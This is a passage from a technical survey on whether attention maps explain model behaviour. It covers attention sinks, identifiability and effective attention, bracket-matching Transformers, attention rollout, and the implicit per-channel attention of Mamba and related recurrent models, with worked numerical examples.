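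A gate does not always remove the sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a small pilot experiment in which a gate halved the largest activations, from 74.9 to 36.2, but did not reduce the attention on the sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) offers a possible reason. The gate weakens the gradients that reach the first token's value vector during training, and can do so while the attention weights stay the same. The gate makes the sink unnecessary, but whether the sink disappears depends on training.

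Gated attention removes the misleading dark first column from the heatmap, but in a model with sinks that column at least lets the reader see that a head is contributing little. The average gate in the element-wise model was 0.116, so the gates suppress most of what the heads compute. The weights of a nearly closed head still sum to 1, and its heatmap can look as meaningful as that of an open one. The reader of a gated model's heatmap therefore needs the gate values as well.

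### What a length leaves out

The contribution αⱼf(xⱼ) is a vector of 768 numbers in BERT, and measuring only its length reduces them to one number. Like averaging per-dimension weights, this hides differences between dimensions, but it also discards the vector's direction. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). Their lengths are 3, 3 and 1, but the first two contributions cancel. The output is (0, 1), which is the shortest contribution.

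The length of a token's weighted vector αⱼf(xⱼ) is more reliable for showing that the token contributes little than for showing that it contributes a lot. If a later layer reads the output along a direction w of length 1, the token contributes the dot product of w and αⱼf(xⱼ). This product cannot exceed the vector's length, so a vector of nearly zero length adds almost nothing in any direction. A long vector may also add nothing, if it is at right angles to w.

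A sink's contribution in a language model is not always close to zero. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the first token's value vectors in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. Their median length was between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head. A sink of this kind with a weight of 0.8 would contribute between 0.04 and 0.24 typical lengths. The other tokens would share the remaining weight of 0.2, so if their vectors have typical lengths, together they would contribute at most 0.2, which is less than the sink contributes at the upper end of its range.

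The sink's value vector also points in an unusual direction, slightly away from those of other tokens, which are roughly at right angles to one another or point in similar directions. Even so, the sink may simply add a constant rather than carry information about the text, since Sun and colleagues found that after normalisation, tokens with massive activations have almost the same vector whatever the text. For models that process both pictures and text, however, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink encodes information about the whole input and influences what the model writes.

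## Transformers whose attention maps do not determine what they compute

A Transformer head can produce exactly the same output with different attention weights, because the contributions of different tokens can cancel. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that such alternative weights generally exist once a text is long enough. Jain and Wallace's classifiers kept nearly the same class probabilities under different weights, while these alternative weights leave the head's whole output vector unchanged, so everything the model computes afterwards also stays the same.

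### More weights than equations

The output of a head for all tokens is the matrix product AT. Row i of A holds the weights that token i gives to every token, and row j of T is the transformed value vector of token j, the vector f(xⱼ) of the previous section. In BERT each row of T has 768 numbers, but the value matrix first compresses each token's vector to 64 numbers, the head dimension. Multiplying by another matrix cannot increase the rank, which is the number of independent directions among the rows, so the rank of T is at most 64, however long the text.

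If a is a row of weights, then a + x gives the same output whenever xT = 0. For a text of 128 tokens and a head dimension of 64, x has 128 numbers and xT = 0 amounts to at most 64 independent equations, so at least 64 directions remain free. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the numbers in x must sum to 0, which leaves at least 63 free directions. In general, with n tokens and head dimension d, there are at least n − d − 1. In a language model, the mask gives token i only i weights, so with a head dimension of 64 the theorem guarantees a free direction only from token 66 onward.

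The weights must also stay positive. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a short enough step in any of the 63 directions keeps them positive. For example, if the head dimension is 1 and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, adding a multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights changes neither their sum (1 − 2 + 1 = 0) nor the output (1 − 4 + 3 = 0).

| Weights | Output | Furthest alternatives with the same output |
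|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.9, 0.05 | 2 | (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.15 | (0.85, 0.15, 0) and (0.925, 0, 0.075) |

In the top row, the dark cell can disappear because the middle value is the average of the other two. In the bottom row it has to stay, because no mixture of 2 and 3 can replace a 1. Brunner and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which one token has all the weight and there may be no alternative set of weights. With 64 dimensions instead of one, a token's vector is less likely to be a mixture of the others, so a weight near 1 probably can't change much. The theorem guarantees that other weights exist, but a reader of the heatmap might not notice the difference.

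### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues suggested removing the part of the weights that has no effect, by projecting each row of A onto the directions x with xT = 0 and subtracting the result. The remainder is called effective attention. In BERT on Wikipedia texts, it was identical to ordinary attention up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two fell as the texts grew to 128 tokens. The large weights that ordinary attention places on separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared in effective attention.

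In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, Sun and Marasović (2021) repeated the comparison on five language tasks and sorted the heatmaps automatically by shape. Maps that consist of vertical stripes, which mostly mark separators and the classification token, became rarer on every task. In paraphrase recognition, their share fell from 31.8% to 13.0%. Separators and punctuation generally lost weight, but the classification token did not, even though Kobayashi and colleagues had found that it also contributes little.

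The effective weight of token j is the dot product of its transformed value vector with a vector that is the same for every token in the row. Separators get very small effective weights because their transformed value vectors are very short. To this extent, effective attention repeats what the vector lengths had already shown.

Effective attention can look quite unlike the weights that produced the head's output. In the same formula, the second vector depends on the original weights only through that output, so effective attention is the smallest set of coefficients that would reproduce it. For the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 in the example above, effective attention is 0.08, 0.16 and 0.25. These coefficients also give 1.15, but the largest belongs to the third token, which supplied only 0.15 of the output, while the first supplied 0.9. Three tokens in one dimension are an extreme case, and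 the distortion in BERT should be milder. Still, Sun and Marasović go too far when they call an interpretation of effective attention accurate because only this part contributes to the output.

Effective weights can also be negative and need not sum to 1. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, consider this a serious flaw because people find probabilities easier to interpret. Their "efficient attention" subtracts only the part of the weights that affects neither the output nor the sum, so the result still sums to 1. They also give a proof that it is never negative, but the proof must contain an error, because the weights 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.76, 0.33 and −0.09. Brunner and colleagues had deliberately kept the signs, reasoning that they might carry useful information.

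### Weights that the head could not have produced

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights from queries and keys. If each query and key has 64 numbers, the matrix of attention scores has a rank of at most 64. Taking the logarithm of the weights recovers the scores, apart from an arbitrary constant in each row, so one can test whether a given set of alternative weights could have come from queries and keys of that size.

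Bhardwaj and colleagues ran this test on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they generated 1,000 alternative weight matrices that satisfied the conditions in the proof. Each matrix required a score matrix of full rank, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This is Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights set by hand, applied to Transformers, and it is a serious one. But low-rank matrices are rare among random ones, so failing to find one by random sampling does not show that none exist. Counting the adjustable numbers suggests that some do. If the keys are fixed, a query has 64 numbers to match an output that varies in 64 directions, which usually leaves no continuous range of alternatives. If the keys can change as well, the queries and keys of a 128-token text contain twice as many numbers as are needed to fix the outputs. About half of the surplus only gives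 other ways to produce the same scores, and the rest leaves room for different weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise conclude that the weights may still not be unique.

They recommend shorter keys, which restrict the possible weights further. Shorter keys did not reduce accuracy in their one-layer classifiers. With keys of four numbers instead of 64, accuracy on IMDB rose from 80.3% to 88.6%.

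### Matching brackets without a stack

The identifiability argument is about one head reading one text. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, asked more broadly whether a model's attention map reveals the algorithm it has learned. They chose a task with a well-known algorithm, predicting the next bracket from the start of a string in a bounded Dyck language. A Dyck language consists of strings of correctly matched brackets, so "[()]" belongs to it and "([)]" does not. A bounded one also limits how deeply the brackets may nest. A closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

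A conventional program keeps track of this with a stack, a list that grows and shrinks only at one end. It adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes the last entry at each closing bracket. After "([]()", only the first "(" is left, so the next closing bracket has to be ")". If a Transformer worked this way, each row of its heatmap would have its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket. Ebrahimi and others had reported such maps in 2020.

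Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can process nested brackets without stack-like attention patterns. They assumed that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. If every bracket contributes something to the second layer, the contributions of matching brackets there must cancel for the model to predict optimally on strings of any length. This balance condition is also sufficient if the first layer keeps the brackets distinguishable and the feed-forward network is large enough.

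The proof that a matched pair of brackets must cancel out in the attention output relies on repetition. A matched pair does not affect which bracket may follow, so it can be inserted into the string thousands of times without changing the correct answer. If each pair left a remainder in the attention output, the remainders would add up until they swamped the contribution of the unmatched bracket. The model normalises the attention output, so only its direction matters, and that direction would no longer show which bracket to close.

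An invented example shows how much the attention weights can vary while still meeting the condition. Each combination of bracket type and depth has its own coordinate. An opening bracket adds 1 to its coordinate, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1 from it. The table shows three possible rows of weights after "([]()", omitting the special token that starts every string.

| Map | ( | [ | ] | ( | ) | Attention output |
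|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 for "round, depth 1" |
| Uniform | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 for "round, depth 1" |
| Lopsided | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 for "round, depth 1" |

All other coordinates are zero, and after normalisation the three outputs are identical. A reader of the lopsided map would conclude that the model was concentrating on the square brackets, which are irrelevant here. Matching brackets do not need equal weights, because a longer value vector can make up for a smaller weight, but the ratio between their weights must be the same for every query.

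A model can solve the task even with a uniform attention map, which has no visible structure. When Wen and colleagues fixed all attention weights to be equal and trained the rest of the network, accuracy was above 99%.

### The maps that training produces

Training might still tend to produce stack-like attention maps. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head Transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of their attention maps did not look like a stack, and the maps changed with the random seed, learning rate and position encoding.

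For one string of 16 brackets, the squared difference between the attention maps of models trained from 40 random seeds averaged 2.20 with information about positions and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. Random maps are a low baseline because they are diffuse and therefore fairly similar, whereas two maps that put all their weight on different cells would differ by 2 in every row. In models with the restricted first layer that the theorem assumes, the average was only 0.24 for one way of encoding the brackets. Weights that the theorem does not constrain may therefore vary little in practice.

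These models had also not fully learned the rule. Their accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 brackets was far from optimal, and it improved when Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that encouraged balance. Some of the disorder in the maps may therefore arise because the models only approximate the algorithm.

Even so, the uniform model shows that a model can match brackets even when its heatmap shows no stack. Wen and colleagues criticize methods that inspect one component in isolation, whether an attention map or a single weight matrix. They accept that readable maps can occur, and they consider their criticism compatible with attempts to work out how a whole model functions. The balance condition is itself an explanation of that kind, since it combines the attention weights with the vectors they multiply.

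### Algorithms recovered from whole models

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, turn a complete Transformer into a readable program. Their method rewrites each attention step as instructions that select positions and average something over them, such as token identities. The full program has a variable for every path through the network, so its size grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method then deletes or simplifies instructions while checking that the program's predictions still match the model's. Huang and colleagues accept the result if the two agree on at least 90% of inputs.

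They often obtained short programs from small models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. One of these programs counts brackets in a bounded Dyck language. The method failed on models that could not handle longer inputs. Wen and colleagues' models could not handle them either, so a whole-model analysis might also fail to find a simple algorithm in those models.

The stack does sometimes appear in the attention map. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, also trained models with two layers and one head, but with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. In their base models with vectors of 64 numbers, between 98% and 99.7% of the second-layer attention from closing brackets went to the matching opening bracket. To check that the models relied on this weight, Sharma and colleagues masked it. In versions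 trained on harder bracket languages, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they masked a random weight.

Neither group explains why one set of models learned a stack and the other mostly did not. One possible reason is the size of the models' vectors relative to the task. A model that adds up all the unmatched brackets has to keep every combination of type and depth separate. The task of Wen and colleagues has 8 combinations, and their models used vectors of 50 numbers. The task of Sharma and colleagues has 200, and their vectors had at most 64 numbers, so it may be easier for those models to look up the one bracket that matters.

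Chance in training also affects which attention weights a model depends on. Sharma and colleagues trained the same architecture to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, and four training runs all reached more than 99% accuracy. Masking the weight between verb and subject reduced three of the models to chance accuracy, but not the fourth, which must have had another way to get the information.

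Models with different attention maps can also implement the same algorithm. Earlier researchers described two algorithms for adding numbers and keeping the remainder, and linked one, Clock, to learned attention and the other, Pizza, to uniform attention. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared hundreds of trained circuits and found that models with either kind of attention represent the numbers in equivalent ways and implement the same algorithm.

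Attention maps have nevertheless helped researchers find algorithms. *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) studies a small Transformer that computes the zeta map, a rule that turns one sequence of up and down steps into another. The model was 100% accurate, and its attention maps were the most important clue to its method. The model attended first to the highest positions, then moved along step by step, and ignored one of the two kinds of step throughout. The researchers then removed all attention to the ignored steps and tested whether the hidden states encoded height. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows the same patterns in more examples to show that they were not hand-picked.

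*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach with a small Transformer that predicts symbols generated by a hidden random process. The model's attention fell on a few recent symbols, which suggested it used only a short window of the past. Tests of the hidden states before and after attention supported this, and the model's predictor almost exactly matched the theoretical predictor for such a window. In both cases, the attention map suggested a hypothesis about a small model with a well-defined task, and other measurements confirmed it.

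### What a position contains in a late layer

The bracket models have only two layers. In deeper models, the token labels on a heatmap are less reliable because each layer mixes information from other tokens into every vector, much as a recurrent encoder does. A large weight on "film" in layer 10 means that a head used the vector at that position, which by then contains information from much of the sentence.

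Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information between tokens, using texts averaging 58 tokens. They used gradients to calculate each input token's share of the total influence on each hidden state. After the first layer, the token at the hidden state's own position had a median share of 30.6%. This fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, a different token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

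Yet the original word remains recognisable. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer back to the input vectors, and the nearest token in the same text was the right one in 93% of cases. If all 58 tokens had contributed equally, each would have a share of only 1.7%, so a word with 10.7% still stands out. The label "film" is therefore correct for the position, but the vector there depends mostly on other tokens.

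### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed tracing the weights back to the input words. Their method, attention rollout, averages the heads of each layer into one matrix A. It then gives the residual connection half of the total weight:

Â = ½A + ½I

I is the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself. Multiplying the matrices of all layers, from the last to the first, gives the share of each input token in each final vector.

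Suppose a two-layer model processes "not good". In layer 1, "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while "not" attends only to itself. If the residual connection counts as much as attention, the vector for "good" becomes 0.4 "not" and 0.6 "good". In layer 2, "good" gives 0.1 to "not" and 0.9 to itself, which become 0.05 and 0.95 with the residual connection. The share of "not" in the final vector for "good" is therefore 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43, although the heatmap of layer 2 shows 0.1.

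Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer Transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, for example after "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, measured how much the prediction changed, and correlated these changes with the classification token's attention to each word. They also tried attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from each word.

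| Layer | Ordinary weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout did much better than the ordinary weights of the later layers. But the ordinary weights of layer 1, where each vector still represents a single word, did almost as well as rollout computed through all six layers. On a sentiment task with a pretrained model, every method did badly. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for ordinary weights and 0.13 for rollout.

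Rollout corrects the labels but keeps the other defects of attention weights. It ignores the value vectors, so a token with a large weight counts in full even if its value vector is tiny, and contributions are counted even when they cancel each other out. It also leaves out the feed-forward networks and gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, whatever its actual share. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies rollout to images, notes that the result does not depend on which class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change.

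In a language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it during rollout stays there. If every later token gives it a weight of 0.8, as is roughly typical of Llama 3.1 405B, each layer transfers 40% of the remaining share to it. After ten layers, the other tokens together keep 0.6¹⁰ of the share, or about 0.6%. Rollout would then attribute almost every prediction to a token that usually contributes little. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but this correction does not address attention sinks.

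*AtMan* (2023) reports an early attempt to use rollout on generative models. The task was to mark the part of a passage that answers a question. Rollout reached an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to each token in turn and measures how the output changes.

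## Recurrent models with one attention map per channel

In a Transformer, the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length. State-space models avoid this growth by processing a text one token at a time, like the recurrent encoders of 2014, and carrying forward a state of fixed size. The best known is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. Each of Mamba's outputs is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, with different weights in every channel, even though Mamba computes no attention weights. These per-channel weights make it similar to the 2018 translation model with a separate softmax for each dimension.

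### A state that decays

A Mamba layer runs a separate recurrence for each channel, that is, for each coordinate of its vectors. In the simplest case, a channel's state is a single number h. At token t, the layer multiplies the old state by a decay factor aₜ between 0 and 1 and adds the channel's input xₜ, multiplied by an input term bₜ. The output yₜ is the new state multiplied by a readout term cₜ:

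hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

yₜ = cₜhₜ

In practice a channel's state usually has 16 numbers, each with its own decay, and the output adds up their readouts.

The decay is aₜ = exp(−rΔₜ), where r is a learned rate and Δₜ is a positive step size that the layer computes from the current token. The step size also scales the input term. A large step removes most of the channel's previous state and gives the current token a large weight, while a small step leaves the state almost unchanged and gives the token little weight. In most earlier state-space models, the step size and decay were the same for every token.

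If the state starts at zero, we can substitute each state into the next. After three tokens, the output is

y₃ = c₃a₃a₂b₁x₁ + c₃a₃b₂x₂ + c₃b₃x₃

The weight of token j in output t is therefore the input term at j, multiplied by all the decays since then and by the readout term at t:

wₜⱼ = cₜ(aₜ ⋯ aⱼ₊₁)bⱼ

With 16 numbers in the state, wₜⱼ is the sum of 16 such products. This rewrites the recurrence exactly, and the weights for all pairs of tokens form a map like an attention head's. But the weights can be negative, because the input and readout terms can be, and they need not sum to 1.

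### Two channels that remember differently

In an invented example, two channels process "not so good". Both receive the inputs 2, 0 and 1, with input terms of 1, 1 and −1 and a readout term of 1. The slow channel keeps 90% of its state at each step, and the fast one keeps 10%. The table gives the weights for the output at "good".

| Token | Input | Weight, slow channel | Weight, fast channel | Average weight |
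|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 2 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| so | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| good | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Sum of weights | | 0.71 | −0.89 | −0.09 |

The slow channel's output is 0.81 × 2 − 1 = 0.62, and the fast channel's is 0.01 × 2 − 1 = −0.98. "Not" makes the slow channel's output positive but hardly affects the fast channel's. The averaged map gives "not" an intermediate weight that is wrong for both channels.

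Within one channel, a token's contribution is a single number, its weight times its input. Differences in the length of value vectors are therefore no longer a problem, but the map alone still does not show what each token contributes. "So" has a larger weight than "not" in both channels but contributes nothing, because its input is zero. Likewise, a negative weight lowers the output only if the input is positive.

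### The hidden attention of Mamba

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived these maps and used them to explain a model's outputs. They compared the number of maps in two small image classifiers, which treat patches of a picture as tokens. A layer of Vision-Mamba-Tiny has 384 channels, while a layer of DeiT-Tiny, a Transformer of similar size, has three heads, so Mamba has 128 times as many maps. Ali and colleagues put the difference at three orders of magnitude because they count a separate map for each number in a channel's state, but the model adds those maps up before using them.

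The 384 maps also have much in common, because all channels in a layer share the same input and readout projections. The maps differ only through the decay rates and step sizes. When each state is a single number, as in the example, the weight between two given tokens has the same sign in every channel. *B'MOJO* (2024) adds that Mamba computes the step sizes through a low-dimensional projection, which makes the channels vary less.

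To draw the maps, Ali and colleagues took the absolute values of the weights and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Taking absolute values hides whether a weight was positive or negative, a distinction that softmax attention does not have. Rescaling makes a map with tiny weights look as dark as one with large weights. The maps resemble those of Transformers, and in both kinds of model, links between distant tokens appear mostly in the deeper layers.

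For its measurements, "The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models" averages the maps over all channels. It tests the averaged weights directly, a version of attention rollout, and a method it calls attribution, which also uses gradients for the predicted class. Mamba's weights don't add up to a fixed total, so rollout scores can't be read as shares, as they can in a Transformer. Positive and negative weights from different channels can also cancel in the average.

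Even the attribution method averages the maps and the gradients separately before multiplying them. Suppose one channel has a weight of 1 and a gradient of 0, and another has a weight of 0 and a gradient of 1. The token doesn't matter to the class through either channel, but the product of the averages is 0.25.

### Removing parts of pictures

Ali and colleagues tested the maps on ImageNet photographs by blacking out between 10% and 90% of each picture and averaging the classifier's accuracy over this range. If a map is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the parts it scores as most relevant are blacked out first, and slowly when the least relevant are blacked out first. The last column gives the difference between the two averages, which would be about zero if the parts were blacked out in random order.

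| Method | Model | Accuracy, most relevant first | Accuracy, least relevant first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | Mamba | 17.3% | 34.0% | 16.8 |
| Averaged weights | Transformer | 20.7% | 40.8% | 20.1 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.8% | 41.9% | 23.1 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6% | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Attribution | Mamba | 16.6% | 39.6% | 23.0 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 15.4% | 48.1% | 32.7 |

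Mamba seems to do better than the Transformer in two of the three comparisons when the most relevant parts are removed first. But its accuracy is lower in all three when the least relevant parts are removed first, and Ali and colleagues suggest that it may simply be more sensitive to black patches. The differences between the two removal orders partly correct for this. By that measure, Mamba's maps are about as informative as the Transformer's with rollout and less informative with the other two methods. Ali and colleagues warn against using the test to call one model more explainable than another.

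They also measured how well each map picks out the object in a photograph. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap with the correct outline was 45.1 for Mamba and 36.9 for the Transformer with averaged weights, 51.5 and 47.9 with rollout, and 54.2 and 60.6 with attribution. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a classifier might recognise a boat partly by the water around it, and a faithful map would then include the water.

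### Adding the convolution and the gate

The recurrence is only part of a Mamba layer. Before it, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it, and an activation function follows. After the recurrence, a gate multiplies each channel's output by a number computed from the current token. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, included these steps in the map:

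H = GWSM

M is the convolution matrix, S holds the factors that the activation function applies, W is the recurrence map, and G holds the gates. Within a channel, the gate multiplies every weight in a row by the same number, so it can't change which token in that row has the largest weight. The gate does affect averages over channels, because a channel whose gate is nearly closed contributes little.

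With the new maps, the differences in the blackout test rose to 34.4 for the averaged weights, 37.2 for rollout and 40.0 for attribution, all higher than the Transformer's. The overlap with object outlines rose to 47.3, 58.5 and 62.5. Wolf and colleagues then removed one component of the attribution method at a time.

| Components in the map | Correctly labelled pixels | Overlap with the object |
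|---|---|---|
| All | 79.6% | 62.5 |
| Without the activation function | 79.3% | 62.4 |
| Without the gate | 75.1% | 55.8 |
| Without the convolution | 70.0% | 50.6 |
| Recurrence only | 72.4% | 53.2 |

The convolution matters most. Without it, adding the gate makes the map worse than the recurrence alone. Wolf and colleagues observe that the convolution smooths the map, which might improve the overlap simply by filling holes in the marked object. Smoothing alone less obviously explains the large improvement on the blackout test, so the fuller maps are probably also more faithful.

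*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) gives a clearer reason to include the convolution. It examines models that read key-value pairs and must recall the value for a given key. The convolution shifts each key one position to the right, so the recurrence stores it with the value that follows. The model then compares the query with the key at one position and outputs the value at the next. A map of the recurrence alone would therefore mark the value's position and miss the key that matched the query. This resembles the German-to-English heatmap that was off by one, but here the cause is known.

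The evidence on text is more limited. Wolf and colleagues tested two language models, with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, by adding the words of a question in order of importance and, separately, by removing the least important words. The new maps improved the score on the first test by about 2% and on the second by 10% to 13%. Wolf and colleagues also used explanations from a small Mamba model to write better prompts for larger models. Accuracy on three reasoning tasks rose by an average of about 6 percentage points with the new maps, compared with 5 with the older ones.

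### Weights in RWKV and Griffin

Wolf and colleagues extended the method to RWKV and Griffin, two other families of recurrent language models. RWKV draws on the Attention Free Transformer, and Griffin combines a recurrence with attention to nearby tokens. Both have a weight for every token in every channel, but the weights have different properties.

| Model | Weight of an earlier token, before the gate | Can be negative | Sum to 1 |
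|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | input term × decays × readout term | yes | no |
| Griffin | input gate × √(1 − a²) × later decays | no | no |
| RWKV | exponential of the key minus a penalty for distance, divided by the total | no | yes |

In Griffin's formula, a is the decay at the token that receives the weight. RWKV comes closest to the translation model of Choi and colleagues, since it in effect applies a softmax over the tokens in each channel. But as in the Attention Free Transformer, an earlier token's score does not depend on the current token, so a map for RWKV shows little about what information was relevant to the current token.

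For RWKV, Wolf and colleagues report removal tests with trends similar to Mamba's. For Griffin, their main evidence is a set of example maps.

### What single channels do

Some of the maps that Ali and colleagues printed seem to come from single channels, but neither they nor Wolf and colleagues tried to explain what any one channel does. Others have since done so, at least for how long a channel retains information. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of short facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. The model best recalled facts near the beginning and end of the list.

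To find the channels that preserve the beginning of the list, they multiplied all the decays from the second token to the last. They counted a channel as long-term memory if more than 70% of the numbers in its state kept at least 70% of their initial value. This criterion is strict, because keeping 70% over 500 steps requires an average decay factor of at least 0.9993. The channels that met it were concentrated in a few layers, especially layer 17.

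Airlangga and colleagues then set the channels' decay factors to zero at the first fact in the three layers with the most of these channels, which erased what the channels had stored so far. Recall of the first fact dropped sharply. Doing the same to an equal number of random channels made little difference.

The experiment shows that the model uses these channels to recall early facts. The comparison with random channels is less informative than it looks, because most random channels would have lost the first fact by the end of the list. The selection also depends only on the decays, so it shows how long a channel retains information. Showing that a channel stores names or verbs in particular would require different evidence.

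Other work suggests that such channels may be hard to find. In the recall models described above, the researchers could not interpret the state directly. They found a readable pattern of keys and values only when they projected the whole state onto the vocabulary. The information was therefore in combinations of channels, like the features that combine many dimensions in the networks studied by Elhage and colleagues. Although the recurrence gives each channel a distinct timescale, it does not make each one represent a different subject.

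*LongMamba* (2025) also analyses the weights channel by channel, to help Mamba use longer contexts. Applied work more often turns the weights back into something like ordinary attention. *SSM-CGM* (2025), a model that forecasts blood glucose, makes the weights positive, takes their logarithm and applies softmax. Softmax undoes the logarithm, so this divides each positive weight by the total. If absolute values are used to make the weights positive, the slow channel in the example gets weights of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. The map is easier to read, but it no longer shows that "good" counted in the opposite direction from "not". The researchers also left the model's direct path from the current input to the output out of the map, so that it would not dominate.

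*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) still finds only a limited number of thorough studies of explanation methods for Mamba.

### One softmax per channel

Feng (2025), in *Element-wise Attention Is All You Need*, kept the softmax and made everything else work channel by channel. In channel c, the score between tokens i and j is

−(qᵢᶜ − kⱼᶜ)²

where qᵢᶜ and kⱼᶜ are single coordinates of the query and the key. Softmax runs over the tokens within each channel, so this is per-dimension attention in the full sense, and the weights depend on the query.

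Each channel of Feng's model can attend to a different token than other channels do, but it compares only one number from the query with one number from the key, so it can't combine evidence from several coordinates. The scoring network of Choi and colleagues, by contrast, used the complete hidden state to compute every dimension's score.

Feng replaced part of the exponential with a polynomial to avoid comparing all pairs of tokens. This turns the layer into a recurrence with a state of fixed size, but the approximation changes the weights. For a query of 1 and keys of 1, 0 and −1, the exact weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A polynomial of order 2 gives 0.57, 0.31 and 0.11, while order 6 gives almost the exact values. Feng reports results comparable to those of ordinary attention, but for time series rather than language.

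### Mamba-2 and one decay per head

In Mamba-2, Mamba's designers reduced the number of attention maps by having all the channels of a head share a single decay factor at each token (Dao and Gu, 2024, *Transformers are SSMs*). A head usually has 64 or 128 channels, as in a Transformer. With 64-channel heads, a layer of 384 channels would have six maps instead of 384.

The reason was speed. Modern processors are built for multiplying large matrices, and Mamba's many separate decays do not fit that form. With one decay per head, the computation becomes

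(L ⊙ QKᵀ)V

where Q, K and V play the same roles as in a Transformer and L contains the products of the decays between each pair of tokens. There is no softmax, so the weights can still be negative. Dao and Gu accepted a slight loss of expressive power in return for a core layer that runs two to eight times as fast and can have a much larger state.

Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters did better on standard tests than the original Mamba with 2.8 billion, even though it lacks separate decays for each channel. This shows that a good language model does not need separate decays, but they could still be useful, since Mamba-2's larger state may explain some of the improvement. Sharing a decay may do little harm because a filler word such as "um" is irrelevant to every channel.

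### Decay on keys and decay on values

Separate decays returned in 2025, in models based on linear attention, but most of them do not bring back a map per channel. Linear attention drops the softmax and stores the past in a matrix Sₜ with one row for each value dimension and one column for each key dimension. Each token adds the product of its value and its key, and the output is Sₜqₜ. A vector of decays can act on either the columns or the rows. If it acts on the columns, the update is

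Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Dₜ + vₜkₜᵀ

where Dₜ is a diagonal matrix with one decay factor for each key dimension. Unrolling this gives

yₜ = Σⱼ vⱼ (Σₘ qₜᵐ dₜⱼᵐ kⱼᵐ)

where dₜⱼᵐ is the product of the decays of key dimension m since token j. The sum in brackets is a single number, and it multiplies the whole vector vⱼ. The separate decays only help to determine that number. If they act on the rows instead, dimension r of the output is

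yₜʳ = Σⱼ dₜⱼʳ (qₜ · kⱼ) vⱼʳ

and the weight of a token differs from one value dimension to the next.

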